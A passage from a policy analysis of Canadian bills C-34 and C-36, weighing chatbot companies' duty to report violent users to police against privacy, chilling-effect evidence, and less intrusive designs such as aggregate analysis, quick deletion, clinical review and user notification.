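In testimony to the committee, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) supported the bill's duty to act responsibly but counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a commission that doesn't exist yet. A future commission could therefore set a threshold for police reports that Parliament never debated. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the committee to make the commission more independent and to build protection of rights into companies' safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Independence matters because a government under pressure after an attack may want to lower the threshold immediately.

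Other civil-liberties groups object more strongly. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026) argues that the bill's duties on chatbots and its age checks unjustifiably limit privacy and free expression. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which the group republished, warns that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 could include the RCMP. The section only partly supports this fear, because it requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service but doesn't require the company to send anybody the chat. The user would still choose whether to get in touch. The group's broader concern, that disclosing police-reporting criteria will encourage companies to report more, is harder to dismiss.

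### Whether monitoring keeps people from seeking help

A reporting duty could lead to more deaths if people who are thinking about violence stop talking to anyone who might calm them down. The most relevant evidence comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times and estimated that these laws raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided therapy or hidden their thoughts, and therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous.

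The estimate is probably too high. People with serious mental illness commit only a few per cent of violent acts, so a 5% rise in all homicides would require a huge change in the behaviour of a small group. States that adopted such laws may also have differed from other states in ways the study couldn't measure. But the study is some evidence that a duty meant to save lives could do some harm, and no comparable study suggests that these duties reduced killings.

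There is also evidence that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. Jon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by about 20% after the public learned in June 2013 of mass surveillance by the US government. Most of those readers were surely harmless, so the study shows a loss of lawful reading, but not whether any terrorist was deterred. American pupils also report discomfort with school monitoring.

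None of this measures what chatbot users would do. Many already know that companies can read their chats, and some describe murders to chatbots anyway. People would probably be more likely to keep quiet if they expected armed police than if they expected the chatbot to offer a counsellor's number. Users could also move to a smaller service, or run a model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Reuters that Bill C-34 would push children towards riskier platforms that Canada can't control.

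### Designs that reduce the intrusion

Some designs would intrude less on users' privacy than having staff read every worrying chat and report the worst to the police. The table compares the misuse each would miss.

| Design | Loss for repeated misuse | Loss for a user seen only once |
|---|---|---|
| Studying groups of conversations | Small, if the misuse forms a pattern | Almost complete |
| Deleting chats quickly | Large, because slow changes disappear | None if software flags the chat at once, complete if it doesn't |
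| Independent clinical review | Some delay | Some delay, with little for the clinician to go on |
| Telling users and letting them appeal | The user may change accounts or hide evidence | The same, and the user may never return |

Anthropic's Clio is the best-known way of studying groups. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explained in *Clio* (2024), a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that could identify someone.

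Clio discards small groups, which protects people whose conversations are unusual but also hides a lone planner whose request resembles nobody else's. A planner whose request resembles thousands of others will be in a large group of mostly harmless people. Clio can still help indirectly by estimating how common a particular mix of questions is, such as the mix Livelsberger asked before the Las Vegas explosion.

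Deleting chats quickly limits what can be exposed through a hack, a lawsuit or a curious employee. Bill C-36 would forbid companies from keeping personal information longer than necessary and require them to consider how sensitive it is. But a company that deleted everything after 30 days could not have seen the two months of messages that convinced police in the case of Darren Zhou, the Florida stalker. It also could not look back after an attack to learn which warning signs its software had missed.

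A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary chats quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. Bill C-34 has a similar rule for social media companies, which would have to keep removed violent content for one year and then destroy it. This compromise depends on the classifier flagging the important conversation, because if it misses a one-off misuser, the company will soon delete the only evidence.

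Having independent clinicians review flagged conversations would take the decision to report a user away from a company that may want to avoid embarrassment. Giansante writes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations to decide whether to tell the police. A clinician might recommend a call from a mental health team where a company's investigator would consider only banning the user or contacting the police. Withholding the user's name until the clinician decides that someone needs to act would further protect harmless people.

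The clinician would still be judging a stranger from text, and a new user may have written only ten lines. Asking the police whether they know the person would help in a case like Van Rootselaar's, but it would reveal to the police that the company was worried about that person. Review also takes time, so the company would need a way to skip it when a user has named a victim and says they are on their way.

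Telling users that a company has reported them would help people like the father in San Francisco correct a mistake. Bill C-36 would let people ask whether a company had disclosed their information to the government. Before answering, the company would have to notify the government body that received the information, which would have 30 days to object if an answer could harm an investigation. If the government body objected, the company would have to refuse to answer and could not reveal the objection. The bill would also give people a right to an explanation when an automated system makes a decision that seriously affects them, and a chance to reply in writing to an employee who can review the decision.

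These rights help only people who think to ask, and most harmless users wouldn't know that a company had reported them. A stronger rule would require the company to tell the user after, say, 90 days unless a court extended the delay. The delay would give the police time to investigate before anyone really planning harm found out. The company could then correct its own records and ask everyone who received the report to do the same, so that one misread conversation doesn't make the user's later ones look more suspicious.
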